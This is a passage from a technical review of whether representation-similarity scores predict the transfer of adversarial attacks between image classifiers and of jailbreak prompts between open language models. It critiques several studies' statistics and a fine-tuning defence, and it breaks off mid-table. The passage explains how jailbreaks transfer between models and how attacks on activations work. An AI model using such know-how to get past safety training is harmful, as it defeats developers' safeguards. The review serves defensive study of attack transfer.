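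The attack budget also matters. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the paper's adversarially trained source fooled DenseNet-121 on 65.3% of images, against 70.7% for an ordinary source. At 16/255, both fooled it on 98.6%. On ImageNette, the adversarially trained source fooled all four targets more often at every budget. At 16/255, it fooled VGG-16 on 96.5% of images, against 61.7% for the ordinary source. Wang and colleagues' low and high rates also come from different budgets, although their sources had different architectures too.

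A strongly robust source may be a poor match for ordinary networks but a good one for robust networks, so the target's training can change which source transfers better. Against a VGG-16 adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, attacks from an ordinary source succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for attacks from a source with the same adversarial training.

To test the general claim, researchers would need to train source networks of one architecture at several levels of robustness and use each to attack the same ordinary and robust targets at several budgets. They should also report gradient similarity and smoothness for each source. This would show whether a robust source transfers well because it is more like the target or because it produces better attacks against networks in general.

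## Testing whether a similarity score predicts transfer between image classifiers

A defender could save work if a private classifier's CKA with public networks predicted which attacks would transfer to it. Klause and Bunzel tested this idea in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, released in January 2025. They report that a model trained on similarity scores predicted some transfer rates with over 90% accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the idea than it sounds, because the model could have reached that accuracy without using the similarity scores.

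### The study of 20 convolutional networks

The networks range from AlexNet, a small early design, to the large RegNet_X_32GF. Six are VGGs, four are ResNets, four are RegNets and three are DenseNets. The networks' CKA scores, averaged over all pairs of layers, range from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

Klause and Bunzel attacked each network and tried the results on the other 19, which gives 380 combinations of source and target for each attack. They used nine attacks from a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, five of them in both targeted and untargeted versions:

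- PGD, the one-step attack (FGSM) and Auto Conjugate Gradient follow the input gradient.
- DeepFool and two attacks by Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that alters the source's prediction. The L0 version counts the changed pixels and the L2 version measures the total length of the change.
- The Square, Boundary and spatial attacks use only the source's outputs. Square tries random patches, Boundary moves a misclassified image towards the original, and the spatial attack shifts and rotates the image.

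The table gives the mean transfer rate for each attack, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| One-step attack | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 92% (3) | 93% (3) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | – |
| Spatial | 94% (3) | – |
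| Square | – | 94% (3) |
| Boundary | – | 94% (3) |

### No consistent correlation

For each source and attack, Klause and Bunzel correlated the source's similarity to each of the 19 targets with the transfer rate to that target. They used four kinds of correlation, each producing 280 results. Similarity seemed related to transfer when the source was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but not when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. No attack showed a consistent correlation across all sources. Replacing mean CKA with their Diagonal Box Similarity, which scores layers at similar depths, raised the highest correlations but lowered the average.

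These results are hard to interpret because they are absolute values. Two unrelated lists of 19 numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.19, and one such pair in 20 has one above 0.46. About 14 of the 280 results would therefore exceed 0.46 by chance.

Taking absolute values also hides whether a correlation is positive or negative, and network size could produce both. In this study, CKA fell as the difference in layer count grew, and larger targets had higher transfer rates. With a very small source such as AlexNet, larger targets would be less similar to the source but have higher transfer rates, so the correlation would be negative. With a very deep source such as a DenseNet, larger targets would be more similar and also have higher rates, so the correlation would be positive. Medium-sized sources would show little correlation. This matches the reported pattern fairly well,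 and the negative correlations would contradict the idea that similar networks share weaknesses.

Klause and Bunzel doubted even their strongest correlations, partly because the transfer rates from AlexNet varied by only seven percentage points. A narrow range makes a correlation less useful, but the correlation can still be real if each rate is measured precisely enough.

### The decision tree

The result of over 90% comes from a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the average of each final group. Its inputs were the two networks' similarity score and the number of layers in each network. Klause and Bunzel trained it on a random 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They counted how often its prediction was within one percentage point of the measured rate, and compared its squared error with that of always guessing the mean.

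The paper gives these results as percentages. The table also shows the number of cases, calculated from the 76 test cases per attack (a fifth of the 380 combinations).

| Attacks tested together | Within one point | Squared error compared with guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Square and Boundary, targeted | 146 of 152 (96%) | 99% lower |
| Carlini and Wagner, targeted | 139 of 152 (91%) | 98% lower |
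| Spatial, untargeted | 56 of 76 (74%) | 95% lower |
| Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | 108 of 152 (71%) | 94% lower |
| One-step, targeted | 21 of 76 (28%) | 69% lower |
| Five white-box attacks, targeted | 11 of 380 (3%) | 15% higher |
| Six white-box attacks, untargeted | 16 of 456 (4%) | 34% higher |
| Single-step attacks, untargeted | 5 of 152 (3%) | 126% higher |

The white-box rows cover attacks that use the source model's gradients, including both Carlini and Wagner attacks. Accuracy exceeded 90% only for the targeted versions of the black-box and Carlini and Wagner attacks, although the abstract claims it did for all versions.

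### Why the tree could succeed without similarity

Klause and Bunzel looked for a pattern in the tree that would explain its accuracy and found none. The explanations that follow are based on the study's design and published figures, and do not appear in the paper.

The first problem is that the two layer counts probably identify the source and target in almost every case, because the 20 networks differ in depth. The random split also assigned individual pairs, rather than whole networks, to the training and test sets. Each target has 19 transfer rates for an attack, and on average about 15 of them would fall in the training set. If the rate depends mainly on the target, the tree can learn each target's usual rate from the training pairs and predict it for the test pairs.

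The authors' plots fit this explanation. The predictions for the successful groups of attacks fall into clusters, and the authors attribute the lower rates to SqueezeNet and AlexNet, which also had the lowest average rates as targets over all attacks. SqueezeNet is most similar to MNASNet, with a CKA of 0.57, but the transfer rate for that combination was among the lowest.

Testing several attacks together created a second problem. The inputs listed in the paper do not include the attack, so each combination of networks appears once per attack with exactly the same inputs. When two attacks share a test, about 80% of the test cases have a twin in the training set. The tree can copy the twin's rate, and whether this works depends on how close the two attacks' rates are:

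- Square and Boundary both average 94%, and the tree was within one point 96% of the time.
- The targeted Carlini and Wagner attacks both average 93%, and the figure was 91%.
- The untargeted versions average 92% and 93%, so a copied rate would often be about one point out. The figure was 71%.

Copying could also explain the tree's failures. The untargeted single-step group seems to contain the one-step attack and the spatial attack, which average 64% and 94%. Guessing the mean of 79% would be off by 15 points for each attack. Copying the other attack's rate would be off by 30 points, so the squared error would be four times as large. The actual ratio was 2.3, and it should be below four because the rates vary around their averages and some test cases have no twin. The tree's poor results for white-box attacks are therefore weak evidence that similarity fails to predict their rates.

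In a separate test on the spatial attack, the tree still reduced the squared error by 95%, so copying is not the whole explanation. However, the tree could still use the layer counts to identify the target in that test.

Finally, the rates for the well-predicted attacks have a standard deviation of only about three points, so a 99% lower squared error means a typical error of about 0.3 points. That is less than the standard error of a 94% rate measured on 1,000 images, which is 0.75 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would take over 6,000 images. Unless the study used that many, the tree was probably reproducing results that the training and test cases had in common.

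CKA may still contribute. Retraining the tree on the layer counts alone would be a simple way to check. If the tree still came within one point on 96% of the targeted black-box cases, CKA would have added nothing.

Klause and Bunzel (2025) repeat the claim in the abstract of the conference version, *Exploring the Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, which they presented that November. The abstract no longer lists DataParallel, a wrapper around the whole network, among the most similar layers, but it mentions no test on networks outside the tree's training data.

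### What the study counted as success

The transfer rates are also in doubt. The preprint does not define success or give the number of images or the perturbation budgets. Its text reports transfer rates for untargeted PGD from 75% on AlexNet to 92% on RegNet_X_32GF, but its table gives a mean of 46% for the same attack. The range does not fit targeted PGD either, because the table gives that attack a mean of 75%, which cannot also be its lowest rate.

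Smallest-change attacks appear to transfer 92% to 93% of the time, more often than the average attack succeeds on its own source (87%). This is even stranger because these attacks stop just past the source's decision boundary, so their images should fool another network less often than PGD's, which go further. Targeted PGD also appears to transfer better than untargeted PGD, although hitting one specific wrong class is normally harder.

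Counting mistakes on unaltered images as successes would raise all the rates, and would raise those of the least accurate targets most. AlexNet makes far more mistakes on ordinary photographs than RegNet_X_32GF does, but its average rate in the study is lower, at 71% compared with 87%.

The transfer figures may be the share of images that the target still classified correctly. Smallest-change attacks would then have high figures because they do little harm to other networks, and untargeted PGD would have the lowest because it does the most. Larger targets would have higher figures because they are more accurate. This explanation assumes that the targets classified most of the images correctly before the attacks, and it does not explain the 87% for attacks on the source itself. It is a conjecture, and checking the raw predictions would settle it.

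Klause and Bunzel conclude that small networks make the best sources and that large networks are the most vulnerable targets. If the figures are reversed, so are both conclusions.

### What a sound test would need

A sound test starts with images that all the networks classify correctly and analyses one attack at a time. It then asks whether the similarity score improves on predictions that need no score. One way to set this up is

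$$\ln\frac{T_{s\to t}}{1-T_{s\to t}}=\mu+a_s+b_t+\gamma F_{st}+\beta S_{st}+e_{st}$$

The left side is the transfer rate on the log-odds scale. The terms $a_s$ and $b_t$ are the source and target effects, $F_{st}$ is 1 if the networks belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, $S_{st}$ is the similarity score, and $e_{st}$ is the residual. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how transfer changes with similarity among otherwise comparable pairs.

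If an analysis leaves out the target effect, similarity and transfer can correlate perfectly even when neither depends on the source. Suppose three targets have transfer rates of 50%, 30% and 10%, whichever source the attack comes from. If every source also has CKA scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with those targets, the correlation between similarity and transfer is 1. But the score does not help to choose between sources, and each target's average transfer rate would give the same predictions.

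The family term prevents a similar mistake. Two ResNets probably have higher CKA and higher transfer than a ResNet and a VGG, but we can tell that both are ResNets without recording activations. Studies that mix ordinary and robust networks, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, also need a term for robustness.

#### Holding out whole networks

A defender wants predictions for a new classifier, so the researcher has to hold out one network and fit the predictive model without any pair that includes it. With 20 networks, this leaves 342 source-target pairs for fitting and 19 transfer rates into the held-out network for testing. The researcher repeats the process with each network in turn. The fitting data should also exclude close relatives of the held-out network, because transfer rates for ResNet-101, for example, are a good guide to those for ResNet-152.

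The new network has no average rate as a target yet, so the baseline is each source's average transfer rate against the other targets. A score can improve on this by predicting which source's attacks transfer best to the new network, or by predicting how vulnerable the network is overall. These results should be reported separately, since a score could rank the sources well and still be off by 20 percentage points on overall vulnerability.

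#### Judging significance by shuffling

Twenty networks form 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each network belongs to 19 of them, so one unusual network can shift a tenth of the data. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation would have to reach about 0.14 with 190 independent observations, or 0.44 with 20. The right threshold for these pairs depends on how strongly they are related, which is hard to know.

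Shuffling the networks' names avoids the problem:

1. Remove the source, target and family effects from the transfer rates and the similarity scores, then correlate what remains.
2. Shuffle the names of the networks in the similarity table, moving each network's row and column together. Leave the transfer table alone.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat this with 9,999 different shuffles.
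4. Count the shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Add one to this count and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.

Each shuffle keeps the structure of both tables but breaks the link between them. Shuffling the 190 scores individually would destroy that structure and make chance results look rarer than they are. The p-value is still approximate because removing the effects beforehand introduces some additional dependence.

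#### How well any score could do

A low correlation can also come from noisy transfer rates. To check this, the researcher can divide the images into two halves, calculate the pair effects in each, and correlate the two sets of results. If the halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the full set is 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Even a perfect score would correlate with the measured pair effects at only about √0.67 = 0.82. For attacks whose rates all lie within a few points of 93%, this maximum could be much lower, and the test might not distinguish a good score from a useless one.

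Few studies of image classifiers come close to this standard. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* runs a separate regression for each target and uses source models of a single architecture, so differences between targets or between source families cannot explain the correlation it finds between gradient similarity and transfer. But the result may not extend across architectures. Hwang and colleagues compare SAT scores from different attacks without a baseline.

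### Changing similarity on purpose

Even a correlation that passes all these checks could have another cause. For example, two networks trained with the same data augmentation might have similar representations, but adversarial examples might transfer well between them because both have smooth losses. Researchers can test whether similarity itself affects transfer by changing how similar the networks are, keeping their architecture, data and accuracy as constant as possible, and measuring whether transfer changes too.

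Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, used small networks trained on handwritten digits to test whether a similarity score predicts transfer. They first trained pairs of convolutional networks at different distances from each other in weight space. This distance did not correlate with transfer. However far apart the weights were, the two networks' activations in a late layer remained strongly correlated on both ordinary images and adversarial examples.

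They then trained pairs of networks with a penalty on the correlation between the two networks' activations. Transfer fell considerably, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They tested two types of network against one-step and PGD attacks, limiting either the change to each pixel or the total length of the change. The benefit shrank as the perturbation budget grew from 0.05 to 0.20, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The largest budget is about 51/255, far above the usual limits for photographs, and the authors suggest that changes of that size may take images outside the range the networks were trained on.

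The penalty also helped when combined with DVERGE, which trains networks to have different weaknesses. Pairs that started with decorrelated activations had lower transfer after DVERGE training than pairs that did not.

In another experiment, they built a network with two separate routes through its narrowest part and penalised correlation between the routes, which shared the layers before and after. Each route reconstructed the image, and a classifier labelled both reconstructions. Under attack, at least one of the two labels was correct more often than the label for the output of an ordinary network of the same kind. Having two chances to be right explains some of this improvement. But at least one label was correct more often when the routes shared fewer layers, which suggests that sharing layers had given the routes common weaknesses.

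Wiedeman and Wang's experiments are better evidence for a causal link than Klause and Bunzel's correlations, but classifying digits is an easy task, and the penalty may have changed more than similarity. It could have made adversarial examples from both networks transfer less well to any model, or made both networks harder to attack from any source. Wiedeman and Wang measured the correlation of activations, not CKA, so the result supports the general idea of shared features more than it supports any particular score.

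A third network would help separate these explanations. Suppose a researcher trains source A to differ from target B and has an independently trained network C. If attacks from A transfer less to B than before but equally well to C, the change is specific to A and B. A has become a worse source if its attacks transfer less to both. Repeating the test with several penalty strengths would show whether transfer falls steadily as similarity does.

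Experiments like this can also show when training has lowered a similarity score without making an ensemble robust, which a correlation across existing networks would not reveal. In the *TRS* experiments described earlier, training reduced gradient similarity within an ensemble on ordinary training images, but PGD still defeated the ensemble completely.

### Choosing sources for a security test

A company that wants to test its classifier against transfer attacks has to decide which source networks to use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing them by CKA. They argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so the test should use some sources that resemble the classifier and some that do not:

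1. Calculate the classifier's CKA with each candidate source.
2. Put candidates with a CKA of at least about 0.55 in a similar group and those with at most about 0.35 in a dissimilar group.
3. Choose at least one source from each group and more than two in total, ideally five or more.
4. Make adversarial examples on these sources and try them on the classifier.
5. Use regression to turn the results into an estimate of risk.

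For Diagonal Box Similarity, they suggest thresholds of about 0.70 and 0.45. They report no experiment with the procedure and give no formula for the regression.

#### The evidence behind the thresholds

Cox and Bunzel rely on the study of 20 networks, which Bunzel co-wrote, and say it showed that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks. This reading is generous, because the study found no consistent correlation and called for more research before generalising from the decision tree.

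The two papers also use the term "black-box" differently. In the earlier study, it covers attacks that use only the source's outputs, such as Square and Boundary. Cox and Bunzel use it for any attack by someone with limited knowledge of the target, who can still download a source and use its gradients. The tree predicted some gradient-based attacks well, including Carlini and Wagner's, but did worse than guessing the mean when tested on all the white-box attacks together.

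They also cite the finding that transferable adversarial examples span about 25 dimensions as a sign that different networks' weaknesses are likely to overlap, but that figure applies only to one pair of fully connected digit classifiers.

The thresholds would be hard to apply even if CKA did predict transfer. In the earlier study, 0.55 is two standard deviations above the mean and 0.35 is two below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs reach 0.55. Four pairs include at most eight networks, so at least 12 of the 20 networks would have no source in the similar group. SqueezeNet and MNASNet are the only pair known to reach 0.55, and the recorded transfer between them was unusually low.

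A fixed threshold is also unsuitable for CKA averaged over all pairs of layers, because even identical networks don't score 1. If a three-layer network has a CKA of 0.3 between neighbouring layers and 0.1 between the first and last, it scores only 0.49 against an exact copy of itself. Any threshold above that would classify the copy as dissimilar, even though the copy would be the best possible source for an attack.

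#### The case for varied sources

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* gives some direct evidence, independent of CKA, for the advice to use varied sources. Its attacks on ImageNet use four sources at once. One group of sources contained a ResNet, a VGG, a DenseNet and a DPN (another convolutional design). The other groups each contained four members of a single family. The table gives average success rates for MI-FGSM, an attack with momentum, at a budget of 16/255. The last column leaves out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, two of the eight targets, because they were also sources in their own family's group.

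| Four sources | All eight targets | Without VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| VGGs | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| DPNs | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| ResNets | 73.3% | 65.6% |
| DenseNets | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 78.5% | 71.9% |

In the last column, the mixed group did about seven points better than the average single-family group, but only two points better than the DenseNets. There was only one mixed group, so some of its advantage could come from the particular networks in it.

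The number of sources had a larger effect. With the same attack, average success rose from 72.6% using four fixed networks to 93.2% using 20 networks at every step. The paper's method, Selective Ensemble Attack, draws four of the 20 at random for each step. It reached 88.4% with about a fifth of the computation needed to use all 20. Across eight attacks, it improved on four fixed sources by an average of 8.5 points. Adding more candidates helped less beyond about 20.

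Random selection also did slightly better than a method that learned which sources to favour. With two sources per step, random selection without repeats succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the learned method. This comparison does not test selection by similarity, but it makes random selection a sensible baseline for any similarity-based rule.

The same paper uses gradient similarity to explain its results, but this evidence is less convincing than the attack itself, because the larger drop in similarity came with the smaller gain in success. Rotating among four networks instead of three raised average success on four defended targets from 30.8% to 35.1%, while the gradient similarity between successive steps fell from 0.0023 to 0.0022. Using all four networks at every step reduced the similarity within a step from 0.0062 to 0.0055, but raised success by only 0.1 percentage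 points.

#### Other ways to choose

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) selects object detectors by the cosine similarity of their gradients. At each step, it finds each remaining candidate's highest similarity to any detector already chosen, then adds the candidate with the lowest such value. If one candidate has similarities of 0.02 and 0.10 with two chosen detectors and another has 0.06 with both, it adds the second, because 0.06 is lower than 0.10.

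Gradient similarity has better support than CKA as a predictor of transfer, but choosing networks with dissimilar gradients is likely to select those with very noisy gradients, because noise lowers the cosine between gradients. Such a network looks different from all the others but may just be a poor source of transferable attacks. Checking how well each candidate's attacks transfer on average would help exclude these networks.

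A source network's robustness does not seem to predict transfer well either, at least among defended networks. Fenaux and colleagues ranked defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they resisted AutoAttack, chose one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one to attack the other defended networks. Across nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten sources, even a correlation of 0.5 could arise by chance, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

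For purifiers, Wang and colleagues recommend a source that leaves few locations sensitive to attack. Attacks made through one such source, the diffusion purifier DDIM, succeeded on 80.4% of images on average. Attacks made through a simple averaging filter succeeded on 41.2%, even though that figure includes a 100% success rate against the filter itself. The comparison covers only three sources, but the difference is large.

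The choice of source model can greatly change the result of a security test. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ordinary classifiers at 16/255, the OPS attack fooled ViT-B on 65.0% of images when the source was ResNet-50 and on 92.8% when it was ConvNeXt-B. For Swin-B, the figures were 67.2% and 96.6%. A company that tested only with ResNet-50 would have underestimated its risk. A test should therefore include ordinary and robust sources from several families, and report the highest success rate as well as the average.

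Screening public sources by CKA would save the company little work, because the company can make the adversarial examples once and reuse them for every new version of its classifier. Trying 1,000 images from each of 20 sources then takes 20,000 passes through the classifier and measures the transfer rates directly. A stable CKA score takes about 10,000 passes.

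## Representation similarity and transfer between language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway, and it transfers if it also works on another model. Researchers have used CKA and nearest-neighbour scores to test whether jailbreaks transfer better between language models with similar representations.

### What changes when the input is text

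Image attacks can change each pixel by a small amount, so studies can compare them under the same perturbation budget, such as 8/255. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has no equivalent budget. Studies of language models instead test the same prompts on every model or generate the same number of prompts on each source model.

Success is also a matter of degree, because an answer can refuse, comply vaguely or comply in useful detail. Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, score the answers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) collected ten answers to each prompt and had a judge score them from 0 to 1. For almost one prompt in five, the ten scores covered the whole range, so judging a prompt by a single answer can be very misleading.

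A prompt's strength is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. Success depends on how many answers the researcher collects. If each answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 10% with one answer and 65% with ten.

Judges also make mistakes. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 500 labelled answers. One of them, WildGuard, classed 71 of 100 garbled answers as harmful. Filtering out garbled text first removed these errors, but the same filter had been used to select the garbled examples. The filter and judge together still missed 28% of the harmful answers.

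### Similarity among 20 open models

Angell, Brinkmann and He compared seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the last token's activations four fifths of the way through the layers. In the Jaccard version of their score, the similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.005, and few pairs scored above 0.5. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from affecting the score directly.

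To measure transfer, they tried the same 10,329 attack prompts on every model rather than making new attacks on each source. They then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it succeeded on another, counting a highest score of at least 0.5 as success. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROCs from the two directions.

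No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. A defender therefore can't assume that a private model is safe from attacks developed on a public model just because the two models have different representations. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A similarity score could save more work for language models than for image classifiers. The full jailbreak test requires generating and judging about 103,000 answers per model, each up to 384 tokens long, while the similarity score requires 10,000 forward passes and no generated text. However, a few hundred prompts would be enough to estimate a rough transfer rate, and the similarity score doesn't measure how strong an attack is on the source model.

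### Other explanations for the relation

A high AUROC does not mean that many attacks transfer. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are strong on the source, and the target fails only on the ten strongest. The AUROC is 1, but only 1% of the strong prompts transfer. If the target instead fails on the 5,000 strongest, the AUROC is still 1, but all the strong prompts transfer. The measure usefully separates the ranking of prompts from the target's overall vulnerability, but it can't estimate a defender's risk.

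The evidence also comes from only 190 distinct pairs of models. The paper counts 380, but both the similarity score and the averaged AUROC are the same in either direction. As with the image classifiers, the pairs are not independent. Only six models have at least 14 billion parameters, so the tighter relation is based on 15 pairs, three of which compare versions of Llama 70B with one another. Angell and colleagues plot the relation but give no correlation coefficient in the main text.

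Model family could explain part of the relation between similarity and transfer. Going by the families listed, 57 of the 190 pairs are of models from the same family. Such models probably share much of their training data and safety training, which could make their representations similar and also make them fail on the same prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues cite Li and others (2025), who found that overlap in training data drives both similarity and transfer. Analysing the other 133 pairs separately would show whether similarity still predicts transfer when the models come from different families.

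The choice of layer probably also makes the relation look stronger than it is. Angell and colleagues used the layer four fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best. Some of that advantage may be chance, so a fair test would choose the layer using some models and measure the relation on others.

Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts also increased both their similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks between them. This intervention supports a causal link better than the correlation does, but imitation can change more than representations, and the experiment covered only three pairs of models. A third model would be a useful control here, as it would be for Wiedeman and Wang's decorrelated networks.

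### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Two models can have a CKA of 1 and still respond differently to an attack that changes their internal activations directly instead of their input. For example, suppose models A and B each represent a prompt by two numbers. A refuses when its first number is positive. B's representation is A's rotated by 90 degrees, and B refuses when its second number is positive.

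| Prompt | A | B | Response of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | Refuse |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | Refuse |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | Answer |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | Answer |

Rotation doesn't change CKA or the nearest-neighbour score, so both are 1. If we subtract 3 from the first number in each model's representation of prompt 1, A's becomes (−1, 1) and A answers, while B's becomes (−4, 2) and B still refuses. To make B answer, we would have to subtract 3 from its second number instead.

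If the rotation angle is $\theta$, the change has $\cos\theta$ times the effect on B that it has on A. The effect on B is 71% as large at 45 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and reversed at 180 degrees, while CKA stays at 1. A change to the prompt has the same effect on both models at every angle because they compute the same function.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for $H$ dimensions. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, an attack on the first network's representation is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker on the second. The typical size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

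Their experiments compare the two kinds of attack in image classifiers, language models and vision-language models, which take both images and text.

| Networks | Attacks on the input | Attacks on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds | Nearly as successful on other networks as on the source | Much less successful on other networks, with some transfer at the first layer |
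| Eight language models, compared in groups with equally wide layers | Not tested; the paper cites earlier work | Almost never transferred |
| 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters | Not tested | Often as successful as on the source |
| 16 vision-language models | Text attacks succeeded on 0% to 100% of prompts, depending on the target | Image attacks rarely transferred in two earlier studies |

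The results fit the theory, but only the first row compares both kinds of attack on the same networks in the same experiment. That experiment used perturbation budgets for images from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about 64/255, which is large enough to change the visible content of an image. In that case, the input attacks may have transferred even if the networks shared no subtle weakness.

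The last row depends on treating an image attack as an attack on the representation. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because vision-language models use an adapter to convert images into vectors for the language model, and each model's adapter does so differently. They found no two models with similar representations just after the adapter. Attacks made directly on those vectors could transfer, which suggests that the adapter was the obstacle. But they also cite studies in which image attacks transferred between models under other conditions, such as when the attack was made for a specific prompt.

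Representation attacks can transfer between models whose coordinates match, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments on 13 versions of Llama show. The versions were the original model and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. The researchers measured the cosine between two models' activations for the same prompt. Unlike CKA, this cosine changes when one representation is rotated.

| Pairs of language models | Average cosine | CKA |
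|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of the same model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent pairs therefore resemble A and B in the example, with high CKA but unrelated coordinates. But the high CKA values are hard to interpret because they come from only 100 prompts. With that few prompts, unrelated random activations 4,096 units wide would score 0.98 because of the small-sample bias described earlier, although the scores near 0.4 suggest a smaller bias here. The paper's formula also omits centring, which can raise the score further.

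The fine-tuned versions also share most of their weights, so their matching coordinates may not be the only reason the attacks transferred. A cleaner test would reorder one model's hidden units without changing its function. CKA and text-attack transfer would stay the same, but cosine similarity would fall and representation attacks should stop transferring. Gupta and colleagues mention permuting weights as a possible defence but did not test it.

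A similarity measure that ignores rotation is reasonable for predicting whether jailbreak prompts transfer, but it would be misleading for attacks on activations.

### When similarity and transfer move in opposite directions

Wertheizer and colleagues made 100 attack prompts on each source model and tested them on the other models. For 13 models in three families, they compared two-way transfer rates with CKA, computed from middle-layer activations on harmful prompts. The rank correlation was +0.91 for pairs within a family and −0.34 for pairs across families. Three other similarity measures also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them.

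Differences between targets can explain both results. The next table shows averages of the published transfer rates, excluding attacks on the source itself. The Mistral family has six models. The other seven are Qwen, Yi and five models that the paper groups with Llama.

| Source | Mistral-family targets | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | 48% | 10% |
| The other seven models | 44% | 8% |

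The transfer rate varies by more than 35 percentage points with the target's family, but by no more than four with the source's. Attacks from models with very different representations succeeded on Mistral-family targets almost as often as attacks from within the family.

The correlation of +0.91 within families comes largely from pooling the families. All 15 pairs in the Mistral family have a CKA of about 1.00 and an average transfer rate of at least 29%, while none of the other 11 pairs has a rate above 19%. A score based only on whether a pair belonged to the Mistral family would have a rank correlation of 0.86 with transfer. Across families, the correlation is negative because Mistral models are unlike the others but easy to fool, while the Llama models, Qwen and Yi are more alike but harder to fool.

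The correlation within families also depends on which models are included. Wertheizer and colleagues left out Hermes-2, a Mistral-family model, because attacks transferred from it much better than to it. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. Excluding a model because of its transfer results makes the remaining correlation less convincing.

Attacks may transfer unusually well between near-copies. OpenChat and Starling had indistinguishable representations of harmful prompts by one of the paper's measures. Attacks from OpenChat succeeded on Starling 78% of the time, compared with an average of 46% for the 17 other sources. In the opposite direction, the figures were 73% and 42%. This is only one pair, but it fits Angell and colleagues' finding that transfer was never weak between highly similar models.

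The negative correlation across families doesn't directly contradict Angell and colleagues, because their AUROC depends much less on how vulnerable each target is overall, and they used different prompts and models. But the correlation does show that CKA can be misleading when used to predict actual transfer rates.

### Training a model away from another's representations

Wertheizer and colleagues propose AnchorRep, a defence that fine-tunes a model to lower the CKA between its representations of harmful prompts and those of a fixed reference model, the anchor. Other terms in the training loss push the fine-tuned model's representations of these prompts towards refusal and are meant to preserve its ordinary behaviour. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no attack prompts.

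The table shows how often about 2,000 attack prompts from 20 source models succeeded before and after the training, following manual checks. About 5% of the prompts came from the defended model's own attack set.

| Defended model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.02% | 1.14% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.87% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.49% | 0.43% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.34% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.14% | 0.95% |

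The evidence for the defence is stronger for some of the five models than for others. Only Mistral showed much transfer without the defence. For Qwen, the defence makes a difference of about four prompts, and the paper's tables give slightly different defended rates for Qwen and Llama-3.

The defended models lost little ordinary performance in most tests. None gave garbled answers to harmless prompts, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points. On the main test of unnecessary refusals, changes ranged from a fall of 7.7 points for Llama-3 to a rise of 6.2 for Qwen. On another such test, Vicuna's refusals rose by 12.8 points.

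#### Whether lower similarity caused the improvement

Wertheizer and colleagues used Qwen-1.5-7B as the anchor and varied the weight of the CKA term for Mistral while keeping the other terms fixed. The last column shows the increase in refusals of safe prompts.

| Weight of CKA term | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Transfer rate | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.0% | 32.4 points |
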